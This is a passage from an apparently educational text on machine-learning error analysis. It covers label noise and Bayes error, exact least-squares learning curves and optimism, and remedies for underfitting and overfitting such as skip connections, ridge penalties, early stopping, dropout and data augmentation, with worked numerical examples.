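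The last correction may slightly favour GPT-5.5, because the human experts reviewed only labels that a panel of GPT-5.5 variants had disputed. But models from families not on the panel also gained about 3 points from it. SANDWiCH, an older specialised system, scored highest of the systems compared on the original labels, but its error rose from 13.4% to 14.8% as the labels improved.

Experts can't always agree on the right label. On the hard examples, three professional lexicographers often chose different senses for the same word. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy rose. The Bayes error therefore depends on both the inputs and how finely the task divides its categories.

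In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. In three sets of questions from public sources, only 4 of the 152 cases they checked were real mistakes by the model. The rest were due to faulty questions, reference answers or grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal.

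Mistakes in labels don't always raise the lowest achievable error, because a model can learn to reproduce them if they follow a pattern. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. For example, a photograph of a sidewinder was labelled as a Saharan horned viper, a similar-looking snake. Their figures imply that EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, gave the original wrong label for at least a third of the mislabelled images that did show one of the benchmark's 1,000 classes. A model would hardly ever match that many wrong labels by chance. A low error on such labels therefore partly reflects how well the model has learned the annotators' mistakes.

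### Training error below the Bayes error

A rule chosen without looking at the training labels can't be expected to beat the Bayes error on the training set. In the first spam example, the best filter gets about 200 of 1,000 training emails wrong, give or take a dozen. These are the exceptions, such as legitimate emails that contain a link. If a model gets only 50 wrong, it must have fitted at least some of the exceptions individually.

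The model can't do this using the link alone, since the exceptions look the same as other emails in that respect. It needs some incidental detail that distinguishes one email from another, such as the exact time of arrival. If the time is unrelated to whether an email is spam, the Bayes error is still 20%, and the model has learned noise that won't help with new emails.

A model may have memorised some noise even if its training error is at or above the Bayes error, because it may also have missed part of the real pattern, which raises the error and can offset the reduction from memorising noise.

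A training error below the estimated Bayes error could mean that the model has overfit, but it could also mean that the estimate is too high, as in the speech example. Held-out error helps to tell the two apart. If it is also below the estimate, by more than chance would explain, either the estimate is wrong for this task or some held-out examples have leaked into the training data.

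## Why does more data shrink variance but leave bias?

Suppose a straight-line model predicts a house's price from its floor area. If it learns from only ten houses, another ten could give quite a different slope. With ten thousand houses, two separate samples would give almost the same line. But it would still be a straight line, and it would still predict the same price for a house by a park and a house by a motorway if their floor areas matched. More examples bring the fitted model closer to the best one in its class, but they don't change which models the class contains.

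The earlier argument about training error above the target showed that the error of the best model in the class lies between the expected training error and the expected validation error. It didn't show how far each is from the best model's error, or how quickly they approach it. For linear regression, these distances and rates can be calculated exactly.

### An exact case

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of several features (measured inputs) plus noise with variance v. The model uses p of these features and finds their weights by least squares, which minimises the average squared error on n training examples. It leaves out the other features, which together contribute b to the variance of the output. All the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

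Since the omitted features are independent of the included ones, nothing in the model can stand in for them, and they act as extra noise. Write s = v + b for the total. Then

expected training error = s × (1 − p/n)

expected validation error = s × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

Breiman and Freedman derived the second formula in 1983. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) restates it as part of a theorem that also covers models with more features than examples. The version here holds only when n is at least p + 2.

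The n noise values, which include the effect of the omitted features, form a vector in n-dimensional space. Its expected squared length is n × s, spread evenly over all n directions. The p features span p of those directions, and least squares removes the part of the vector that lies along them. The part that remains, in the other n − p directions, has an expected squared length of (n − p) × s, and dividing by n gives the formula for the training error.

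For the validation error, start with s, which would remain even if every fitted weight were exactly right. Then add the effect of errors in the weights. Because the features are independent and have variance 1, an error of d in one weight adds d² to the expected squared error. With a single feature x and noise values u, the fitted weight misses the true one by

Σxu / Σx²

where Σ adds up over the training examples. For given inputs, this has mean zero and variance s/Σx². The sum Σx² is about n, so the variance is about s/n. Its exact average is s/(n − 2), which is slightly higher because samples with unusually small inputs do disproportionate harm.

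With p features, only the part of a feature that the others can't reproduce helps determine its weight. The other p − 1 features use up p − 1 of the n directions, leaving n − p + 1, so the average variance of each weight becomes s/(n − p − 1). Summing over the p weights gives the second formula.

The fitted weights are right on average at every training set size, so the bias comes entirely from the omitted features. The validation error therefore splits into the three terms of the squared-error decomposition:

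expected validation error = v + b + (v + b) × p/(n − p − 1)

These are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Only the variance contains n. Omitting useful features also raises the variance, because b appears there too. (If nobody had recorded the omitted features, b would count as irreducible error instead of squared bias, but the errors would be the same.)

For example, take p = 20, v = 1 and b = 0.5.

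| Training examples | Training error | Validation error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 2.53 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| 200 | 1.35 | 1.67 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 1.49 | 1.52 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

Going from 50 examples to 200 lowers the validation error by 0.87, but going from 200 to 2,000 lowers it by only 0.15. Beyond that, more data could lower it by at most another 0.02, so this model would never reach a target of, say, 1.2.

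### Adding the missing information

Now suppose the omitted part is five features and the team adds them to the model. This raises p to 25 and lowers b to zero, so s falls from 1.5 to 1.

| Training examples | Validation error with 20 features | Validation error with 25 features |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.83 | 7.25 |
| 36 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 50 | 2.53 | 2.04 |
| 200 | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| 2,000 | 1.52 | 1.01 |

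With 200 examples, the larger model has an error of 1.14, below the 1.5 that the smaller model can't get below even with unlimited data. The larger model reaches 1.5 with 76 examples. With 30 examples, however, the smaller model has the lower error. The larger model has no bias, but estimating 25 weights from so few examples gives it a variance of 6.25, compared with 3.33 for the smaller one. The two models have equal error at 36 examples.

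The new features help only because they carry information. Five useless ones would leave s at 1.5 and raise the validation error at 200 examples from 1.67 to 1.72.

A Dutch forecasting contest gave researchers a similar choice between more examples and better information. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 had a child between 2021 and 2023. Some trained models on government register data for about 4 million people, while others used survey data with known outcomes for only 987. The contest scored predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the people who had a child and raises few false alarms.

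The best register model had an F1 score of 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Part of the difference arose because births were more common in the survey sample, which tends to raise F1. Two ways of adjusting for this lowered the survey model's score to 0.68 and 0.63. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 0.56 to 0.69, so the survey model's lead is uncertain. But the survey model did about as well as the register model or better, with roughly one four-thousandth as many examples.

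The register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 examples. It lacked the answers to a survey question about whether and when people intended to have children. A simple model using only those answers scored 0.64 on the survey data, before any adjustment. The registers also had useful information of their own. When Sivak and colleagues gave the survey model the register model's prediction as an extra input, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 for people with both survey and register data.

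### Optimism

The gap arises partly because each training label influences the model's prediction for its own example. Statisticians measure this by the model's optimism. Keep the training inputs, draw a fresh label for each one, and compare the model's error on the fresh labels with its training error. The optimism is the expected difference. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give a general formula for squared error:

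optimism = (2/n) × the sum of Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) over the training examples

Here yᵢ is the label of example i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it, and Cov is their covariance, which is large when the two tend to rise and fall together.

The proof is short. Let y be a training label, y′ a fresh label for the same input and ŷ the prediction. Then

(y′ − ŷ)² − (y − ŷ)² = y′² − y² + 2yŷ − 2y′ŷ

The first two terms cancel on average, since y and y′ come from the same distribution. The fresh label y′ did not affect the prediction, so the average of y′ŷ is the average of y times the average of ŷ. That leaves twice the average of yŷ minus twice the product of the averages, which is 2 Cov(y, ŷ).

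The nearest-neighbour classifier from the first section, with 10% of its labels wrong, is an extreme case because it copies each training label. If the labels are coded as 0 and 1, the covariance of a label with its copy is the label's variance, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The optimism is twice that, or 18 percentage points, which is the entire gap between its training and validation error. A model whose predictions don't depend on the training labels has no optimism, even if it predicts badly.

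In least squares, each prediction is a weighted sum of all the training labels. The weight on the example's own label is its leverage, which is how far the prediction moves when that label moves by one unit. The covariance is v times the leverage, and the leverages always add up to p. For a correctly specified model, meaning one that leaves out nothing relevant, this gives

optimism = 2vp/n

The model with 25 features is correctly specified. With 50 examples, its training error is 0.5 and its optimism is 2 × 1 × 25/50 = 1, so its expected error on fresh labels at the same inputs is 1.5. Its validation error is higher, at 2.04, because validation examples also have new inputs, some of which differ from the training inputs in ways that magnify the errors in the weights. With 2,000 examples, the new inputs add less than 0.001, so almost all of the gap between training and validation error is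 optimism.

If v is known, Mallows' Cp estimates prediction error without held-out data by adding 2vp/n to the training error. Rosset and Tibshirani extend the method to new inputs. They calculate that when there are half as many features as examples, estimating v as well makes the variance of the result about 16 times larger. The method also needs a parameter count that reflects how closely the model follows its labels. For the lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets some weights to exactly zero, the right count is the expected number of nonzero weights. Large neural networks have no comparably simple count, so a validation set is usually easier to use.

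### A common limit

When n is much larger than p, the least-squares formulas give a training error of about s − sp/n and a validation error of about s + sp/n. As n grows, training error rises towards s and validation error falls towards s at the same rate.

Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, proved a similar result for a wide range of models that predict probabilities. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With many examples,

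expected validation loss ≈ H + m/(2n)

expected training loss ≈ H − m/(2n)

where H is the shared limit and m measures the model's complexity. If the class contains the true distribution, m is simply the number of adjustable parameters. Least squares fits this pattern. If the noise is normal with known variance s, the logarithmic loss is the squared error divided by 2s, plus a constant, and dividing sp/n by 2s gives p/(2n).

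Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, extended the result to classes that don't contain the truth. The shared limit is then the loss of the best model in the class. The gap is about m/n whatever that limit is. If a model had 1,000 parameters, an m close to 1,000, and 100,000 examples, its gap would be about 0.01 whether the best model in its class had a low or high loss.

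These results describe what happens as n grows while the model stays the same. When n is small, the training and validation errors can be at quite different distances from their shared limit. In the example with 20 features, the training error at 50 examples is 0.60 below the limit, while the validation error is 1.03 above it. At 2,000 examples, both are about 0.015 away.

Learning curves don't all approach their limit at a rate of 1/n. In *Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, 1992), the rate depends on whether the labels are noisy and whether the model's outputs are random, and one of the four types falls as 1/√n. Halving the distance to the limit takes twice the data at a rate of 1/n and four times the data at 1/√n.

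Cortes and colleagues, in their 1993 paper on learning curves, therefore estimate the rate from measurements. Write c for the limit, and suppose that

validation error = c + k/n^α

training error = c − k/n^α

As in the AT&T example, the average of the two errors gives the limit. Their difference is 2k/n^α, and how fast it shrinks gives α.

For example, suppose validation error is 20% and training error is 10% with 1,000 examples, and they are 17.5% and 12.5% with 4,000. Their average is 15% both times, so the limit is 15%. Quadrupling the data halved the difference from 10 points to 5, so α is 1/2. With 16,000 examples the difference should be 2.5 points, giving a validation error of 16.25%.

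Cortes and colleagues used this method to decide whether to spend three weeks training a new network for recognising handwritten digits on all 60,000 of their examples. Curves fitted to results from three smaller training sets predicted that the new network's error on the full set would be less than half that of their existing network. They trained it, and the measured error was close to the prediction. They also noticed that α tended to be smaller on tasks with a higher limit, so harder tasks had both a higher final error and slower progress towards it.

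### Predicting the return on more data

A team deciding whether to buy more data mainly wants to know how far the error will fall. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, summarise a learning curve by two numbers for this purpose. One is the error e at the current training set size. The other is the data-reliance, r, which describes how steeply the error is changing there. The predicted error with d times as much data is

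e + (1/√d − 1) × r

Quadrupling the data lowers the predicted error by half of r, and cutting the data to a quarter raises it by r. As d grows without limit, the predicted error approaches e − r.

To estimate these numbers for networks that classify small photographs into 100 categories, Hoiem and colleagues typically trained 31 copies of each network. They trained sixteen copies on 25 images per category, eight on 50, four on 100, two on 200 and one on 400. They then fitted the errors to a power law with a non-zero limit. The table shows their results for one network, ResNet-18, trained in four ways, at 400 images per category, along with predictions calculated from the formula. "Pretrained" means that the network was first trained on the much larger ImageNet.

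| Starting weights | Layers trained | Error | Data-reliance | Predicted error with 4 times the data | Predicted error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Last only | 79.3% | 1.3 | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Pretrained | Last only | 32.4% | 5.6 | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| Random | All | 27.9% | 18.2 | 18.8% | 9.7% |
| Pretrained | All | 18.9% | 7.3 | 15.2% | 11.6% |

In the first row, random weights produce the last layer's features, and four times the data would lower the error by less than 1 point. The second row has the same number of trainable weights, about 51,000, but its features are much better and its error is 47 points lower. The second and third rows have fairly similar errors, but four times the data would lower the third row's error by more than three times as much as the second's.

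The predictions in the last column are the least reliable. For the third row, the formula gives a limit of 9.7%, the fitted power law gives 5.7%, and a simpler fit to the three largest training sets gives 11.2%. For ResNet-50, a larger network also trained from random weights, the power law gave a limit of −2.2%, which is impossible for an error rate. The current error and the data-reliance were much more stable. Hoiem and colleagues think their curves can extrapolate accurately only to about four times the size of the largest training set.

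The formula also assumes that the error falls roughly as 1/√n, so it predicts too low an error when the true rate is faster. In the least-squares example with 20 features, the error at 200 examples is 1.67 and the data-reliance is 0.37. For 800 examples, the formula predicts an error of 1.48, which is below the limit of 1.5. The correct value is 1.54.

One way to check a fitted learning curve is to fit it without the largest training sets and see how well it predicts the error at those sizes. Viering and Loog recommend holding out some sizes because a formula can overfit a learning curve just as a model can overfit its training data. When Hoiem and colleagues predicted the error at 400 images per category from smaller sizes, they were typically off by 0.85 percentage points across 16 classifiers.

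Medical studies often have far fewer examples, and the evidence there is mixed. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted power laws to the performance of chest X-ray classifiers and found that the slope at about 50 examples correlated strongly with the level at which performance plateaued. This can help rank classifiers, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for any one of them. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes the accuracy of extrapolation as variable.

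The test set can also be too small. In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2013), Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues studied classifiers that identify cell types from the light the cells scatter, trained on 5 to 25 examples of each type. They found that if the test set is equally small, random errors in testing can completely hide the learning curve. They concluded that testing a good classifier usually takes 75 to 100 examples.

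Even a curve that fits well doesn't show why the error is falling. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) analyses a learner that masters each situation the first time it comes up. If all situations are equally common, its error falls exponentially. If a few are common and many are rare, its error can fall as a power law, much like that of a model that is averaging away noise. The forecast may be the same in both cases, but if rare situations are the cause, deliberately collecting them could help far more than adding random examples.

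### What the derivation assumes

Several conditions must hold for more data to remove variance but leave bias. One is that the class of models stays the same as the data grow. If the team adds features or enlarges the network as it gets more data, bias can fall too.

For the bias to stay the same, any regularisation also has to keep the same strength relative to the average loss. Suppose a penalty on large weights shrinks a true weight of 2 to 1.6 on average. If the penalty stays in proportion as examples are added, the weight stays near 1.6 and the squared bias from it stays near 0.16. If a fixed penalty is added to the total loss instead, its influence and the bias both shrink as the number of examples grows.

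The least-squares formula requires at least two more examples than parameters (n ≥ p + 2). The expected validation error is infinite when n equals p or p + 1. Models with more parameters than examples behave differently, and adding data can make them worse for a while.

The exact figures also depend on the features being normally distributed. In simulations with 100 examples and 50 features, Rosset and Tibshirani found that the formula for the extra variance at new inputs was still very accurate for uniformly distributed features, but its estimates were noticeably too low for features that often took extreme values.

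Finally, the examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the model will face, so n must count independent examples, not rows in a file. Beleites and colleagues had about 2,500 measurements of single cells, but from only a few blood donors and laboratory batches. Their classifier recognised 91% of the cells from one breast cancer line when they split the measurements at random, but 31% when they kept each batch entirely in training or entirely in testing. Measuring more cells from the same batches would have raised n but done little to reduce the variance between batches.

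## Which changes cure underfitting, and which cure overfitting?

Validation error is training error plus the gap, so a change to a model can help by lowering either. Most changes affect both, often in opposite directions, and help only if the sum falls. Ng's simplest advice is to enlarge the model when avoidable bias is high and to collect more data when the gap is wide. Doing both without limit would work very well on many problems, but large models are slow to train and the supply of relevant data is limited, so teams need other remedies too.

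| Change | Usual effect on training error | Usual effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Falls | Widens, unless regularisation holds it back |
| New, informative features | Falls | Can widen or narrow |
| Weaker regularisation | Falls | Widens |
| Longer or better optimisation | Falls | Often widens |
| More training data | Rises | Narrows |
| Data augmentation | Rises | Narrows |
| Weight penalty, dropout or early stopping | Rises | Narrows |
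| Fewer features or a smaller model | Rises | Usually narrows |

### Lowering the training error

Adding layers to a neural network, or features to a regression, lets the model fit patterns it missed before. But training error can fall even when the additions are useless. In the earlier least-squares problem with 200 examples, adding the five missing features lowers the training error from 1.35 to 0.88. Adding five useless features instead also lowers it, to 1.31, but raises the validation error.

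Ng suggests finding features worth adding by looking at about 100 training examples that the model gets wrong and counting the likely causes. In an example with four audio clips, three have loud background noise, two have a speaker far from the microphone, and one has a fast speaker, so the team would work on noise first. The team should also check whether a person can make out the words, since some of these errors may be irreducible.

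The team can easily check whether regularisation is causing a high training error by turning it off and training again. If the error hardly changes, either the model lacks capacity or training hasn't found the best fit the model is capable of.

### When a larger model fits worse

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained "plain" networks, which simply stack one layer on another, to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. A network with 56 layers had higher training and test errors than one with 20. Overfitting can't explain this, because it would have lowered the training error.

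Lack of capacity can't explain it either. Adding 36 layers that pass their input on unchanged to the trained 20-layer network gives a 56-layer network with exactly the same training error. The best 56-layer network must therefore fit the training data at least as well as the 20-layer one, but training did not find it, which is an example of what Bottou and Bousquet call optimisation error.

To fix this, He and colleagues added skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. If a group of layers in a plain network turns its input x into F(x), the same group with a skip connection produces F(x) + x. To pass the input on unchanged, the plain group has to learn to copy it, while the group with a skip connection only has to make F(x) zero. These skip connections add no parameters.

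The table gives the validation errors on ImageNet for networks with and without them.

| Layers | Plain network | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Without skip connections, the 34-layer network had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training. With skip connections, its training error was considerably lower. On CIFAR-10, the test error of networks with skip connections fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56. At 110 layers, the error was above 60% without skip connections, but 6.43% in the best of five runs with them.

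*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports the training losses of simplified versions of these networks. Going from 32 layers to 44 raised the loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks and from 0.055 to 0.083 in networks with skip connections. In that experiment, skip connections reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The comparison may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the 44-layer plain network may have been slower to train. It needed a learning rate (the size of each step in the search) a tenth of the others', but all the networks trained for the same number of epochs (passes through the data).

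Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, studied why deep networks without skip connections are hard to train. They moved the weights of trained networks in two random directions and plotted how the loss changed. With 20 layers, the surface was a fairly smooth bowl whether or not the network had skip connections. With 56 layers and no skip connections, it was chaotic, and in large regions the downhill direction didn't point towards the minimum. A 156-layer network without skip connections couldn't be trained. Two directions show very little of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, but measurements of the curvature in the full space agreed with the plots.

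Skip connections kept the loss surface smooth, and so did widening each layer. A larger model can therefore be easier to train and reach a lower training error, even if the smaller model already had enough capacity.

### Checking whether the search has failed

The quickest check is to train on a handful of examples. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a 2019 guide by Andrej Karpathy, recommends using as few as two and enlarging the model until it reaches the lowest possible loss, such as zero. Almost any network can memorise two pictures, so failure probably means there is a bug. Lightning AI's online course *Deep Learning Fundamentals* expects 90% to 100% accuracy on a single batch, the small group of examples used for each weight update. Augmentation and strong penalties should be off for this test, because either can keep the loss above zero.

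A network that passes may still fit the full training set badly. It may lack the capacity for that many examples, or more examples may make good weights harder to find.

Karpathy's guide has two other simple checks for bugs. One is to look at the loss before training. With ten classes, a network that gives each the same probability should have a log loss of −log(1/10), or about 2.3. The other is to train a copy with every input set to zero. If the real model does no better than this copy, it isn't getting any information from its inputs.

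The most convincing evidence that training failed to find good parameter values is another set of values for the same parameters that does better on the full training set. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* shows that such values can be constructed from a smaller network, and Ng's spam example takes them from a different learning algorithm. Changing the optimiser or learning rate may also find them.

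Ng applies the same idea to a program that learns to fly a helicopter in a simulator by minimising a cost, such as the squared distance from the desired position. Suppose it flies much worse than a human pilot. If it flies well in the simulator but badly in reality, the problem is the simulator. If it flies badly in the simulator too, the team should compare the pilot's cost with the program's. If the pilot's cost is lower, the program has failed to minimise the cost. If the pilot's cost is the same or higher despite the better flying, the cost is a poor measure of good flying.

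Failing to find weights that give a lower training error doesn't prove that a model lacks capacity. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their plain networks for three times as many steps, and the deeper networks still had higher training error than the shallower ones, although better weights existed. If several optimisers and learning rates all level off at the same training error, lack of capacity becomes more likely, but it isn't certain.

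### Shrinking a single weight

Most remedies for overfitting accept a higher training error in return for a smaller gap. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, is simple enough to calculate both sides of this exchange. With one feature x and one weight w, it chooses w to minimise

average of (y − wx)² + Lw²

where the average is over the training examples and L sets the strength of the penalty. Scale x so that the average of x² is 1. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

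penalised estimate = ordinary estimate / (1 + L)

where the ordinary estimate is the least-squares weight, with no penalty.

Suppose the true weight is 1, and the ordinary estimate is right on average but has variance V. The penalised estimate averages 1/(1 + L), which is too small by L/(1 + L). Its variance is V/(1 + L)². Adding the squared bias to the variance gives

expected error = (L² + V) / (1 + L)²

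This is the expected squared error in the weight. If x² also averages 1 over new examples, the expected squared error on them is this quantity plus the noise variance. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives the formula for any number of weights.

If V is 0.5, the expected error without a penalty is 0.50. A penalty of L = 0.5 lowers it to (0.25 + 0.5)/2.25, or 0.33. The penalty adds 0.11 of squared bias but cuts the variance from 0.50 to 0.22.

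The penalty raises the training error. The ordinary estimate has the lowest possible training error, and moving the weight a distance d from it adds d². Here the penalty moves the weight by a third of the ordinary estimate, whose square averages 1 + V = 1.5, so the training error rises by an average of 1.5/9, or 0.167. The validation error falls by 0.167, so the gap between the two narrows by 0.333. The penalty is worthwhile because it narrows the gap by more than it raises the training error.

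With V at 0.5, any L between 0 and 2 is better than no penalty. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) cites a general theorem by Hoerl and Kennard from 1970 that some positive penalty always gives a lower expected squared error in the weights than none. The theorem doesn't specify the size of that penalty, which can be very small.

### Retuning the penalty as data grow

With ten times the data, the variance V falls to 0.05. The same penalty L gives an expected error of (0.25 + 0.05)/2.25, or 0.13, compared with 0.05 without a penalty. The penalty raises the training error by 0.117 but narrows the gap between training and validation error by only 0.033, because there was little variance left to remove.

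The best value of L in this example is V itself, and the lowest expected error is V/(1 + V).

| Amount of data | Error with no penalty | Error with L = 0.5 | Best L | Error with best L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 2.5 times | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| 10 times | 0.050 | 0.133 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 100 times | 0.005 | 0.113 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

A penalty of L = 0.5 was the best choice for the original data, but it does harm once the team has more than 2.5 times as much data. With a hundred times as much, nearly all of the error is bias from the penalty. The training and validation errors would then look like underfitting, and a team might enlarge the model when it only needed to weaken the penalty.

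*Designing for Prediction* (2026) considers models with many weights, drawn from a distribution with mean zero and a common variance. It proves that the best penalty on the total loss is then the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights, whatever the inputs look like. The total loss is n times the average loss, so the best penalty on the average loss is proportional to 1/n. Nobody knows the noise and weight variances in advance, so in practice teams choose the penalty by validation error.

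*Ridge Regression* (2019) points out a small flaw in that method. Because part of the data is held out, the penalty is tuned for a smaller training set than the final one. If the team chooses L on 80% of the data and then trains on all of it, L will be about 25% too high. In the example with V = 0.5, this would raise the expected error only from 0.333 to 0.337, so it matters far less than keeping an old penalty after a tenfold increase in data.

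Neural networks show a similar pattern. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. In *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, Wang and Aitchison (2024) trained two kinds of image classifier on between 80,000 and 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. The best weight decay fell roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the training set.

Wang and Aitchison argue that weight decay gradually erases old updates, so the weights are a moving average of recent ones. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by 1 part in 10,000, so the average covers roughly the last 10,000 steps. With batches of 100 pictures, that is about three epochs on a dataset of 320,000 but less than one on a dataset of 1.28 million. They found that the best span, measured in epochs, stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, so weight decay should be about a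 quarter as strong with four times the data. They found the same pattern in a small language model, but with only one run per setting.

### Early stopping

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, starts from small weights and improves them step by step. Early stopping ends training when validation error stops falling, before the model has fitted all the noise it could.

For linear regression, this has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty. Ali and colleagues analyse gradient descent that starts from zero and takes very small steps. In the one-weight example, the estimate after time t (the number of steps times their size) is

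ordinary estimate × (1 − e^(−t))

At t = 1.1, the estimate is two thirds of the ordinary one, as with L = 0.5, and the expected error is again 0.33. With ten times the data, the best stopping time is about 3.0, and stopping at 1.1 would give an error of 0.13, the same as keeping L = 0.5. Using validation error to decide when to stop automatically adjusts for the amount of data, unlike always training for the same number of epochs.

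With several features, ridge and early stopping both shrink a weight more if its feature varies less, but by slightly different amounts. Suppose a second, unrelated feature has an average square of 0.1 instead of 1. With L = 0.5, ridge keeps 17% of the ordinary estimate of that feature's weight, while stopping at t = 1.1 keeps 10%. Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error in the weights under early stopping is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge with L = 1/t. If both methods are tuned optimally and the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the ratio is at most 1.22. These results are for least squares, and the comparison is only an analogy for neural networks.

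It is also possible to stop training too early. Karpathy has often seen people stop when the validation loss seems to level off, but he says that networks keep improving for a surprisingly long time. He once accidentally left a network training over a winter break, and by January it was the best of its kind.

### Dropout and data augmentation

Dropout switches off part of a neural network at random during training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced a version in which each hidden unit (one between the input and output layers) has a 50% chance of being left out each time the network sees a training example. A unit therefore can't rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes. When the network makes predictions on new examples, it uses all the hidden units but halves their outgoing weights,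 because about twice as many are active as during training.

Each random selection of units is a different, smaller network, and all these networks share the same weights. Using the full network with halved weights approximates averaging their predictions, which reduces variance because the smaller networks' mistakes partly cancel out.

| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
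| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Speech (TIMIT) | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Photographs (ImageNet, 2010) | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| News articles (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% |

Dropping 20% of the input pixels as well lowered the error on digits to 1.1%. Some of these comparisons probably overstate dropout's benefit. The 1.6% was the best published result for a standard network, and Hinton and colleagues also changed how they limited the weights. For speech and photographs, they chose the network design that worked best with dropout.

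*Towards Dropout Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) reports both training and test errors for two image classifiers. Without dropout, the training error fell rapidly to zero while the test error stayed at about 0.9%. With dropout in the pooling layers, which summarise small patches of the image, the training error fell more slowly and the test errors dropped to about 0.60% and 0.53%.

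Data augmentation makes extra training examples by altering existing ones, for example by shifting, rotating or stretching a picture. The changes must not alter the right answer, so mirroring is fine for a picture of a cat but not for a "b", which would become a "d".

According to lecture slides from SDSU, small random changes to the inputs can be equivalent to a penalty on the weights. The one-weight model shows why. Add random noise e, with mean zero and variance q, to each input. The prediction error becomes (y − wx) − we, and its average square is

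average of (y − wx)² + qw²

This is the ridge formula with q in place of L. Realistic alterations can do more, because they train the model to ignore irrelevant differences between pictures.

In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) measured how much training data augmentation and regularization can replace. They trained Vision Transformers with 28 combinations of augmentation, dropout-like methods and weight decay. With the best combinations, models trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures did about as well as the same models trained without these methods on a dataset ten times larger. Reaching the same accuracy still took about the same amount of computation. They warn that these methods can't make up for missing data when the dataset is arbitrarily small.

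On the larger set, the same methods mostly made the models worse. With the total computation held fixed, each picture appeared 30 times during training instead of 300, and any augmentation or regularisation hurt all but the largest models. With ten times the computation, these methods helped more of the models but still hurt the smaller ones. As in the ridge example, a setting that helps with little data can cause underfitting with more. The amount of training also matters, because a model trained on each picture only 30 times has had less chance to memorise it.

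Augmentation helped in many more cases than dropout and similar methods did. For small datasets, starting with a model already trained on a large dataset helped even more. On a set of about 3,000 pictures of pets, no model that Steiner and colleagues trained from scratch performed nearly as well as one they had first trained on a larger dataset and then adapted.

### Enlarging the model or shrinking it

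A team can also reduce variance by using fewer features or a smaller network. Ng advises against shrinking the network, because adding regularisation usually gives better results. He says that a larger network will usually do at least as well as a smaller one if the team chooses the regularisation strength by validation error, and that the only reason to avoid a larger network is the extra computation. In the lecture slides *Regularization for Deep Learning*, Goodfellow (2016) likewise says that the best model is a large one with appropriate regularisation.

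The one-weight example shows why this is plausible. Dropping the feature sets the weight to zero, which removes all the variance but leaves a squared error of 1. Keeping the feature without a penalty gives an error of V. The best penalty shrinks the weight part of the way to zero and gives an error of V/(1 + V), which is lower than either. With V = 0.5, the three errors are 1, 0.5 and 0.33.

The argument is weaker if many of the features are useless, because one penalty has to suit all of them. Suppose there are ten unrelated features, each with V = 0.5, and one has a true weight of 1 while the rest have true weights of zero. Without a penalty, the total error is 5. The best shared penalty reduces it to 0.83, but dropping the nine useless features reduces it to 0.5, or 0.33 with a penalty on the one that remains. Dropping the useful feature by mistake would leave an error of at least 1, and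 it may be hard to tell which feature is useful from a small training set.

Ng makes a similar exception for small training sets, where choosing features carefully can be very useful. Cutting 1,000 features to 900 is unlikely to add much bias, but cutting them to 100 might. When data are plentiful, Ng says, it is now more common to give a neural network all the features and let it learn which ones to use.

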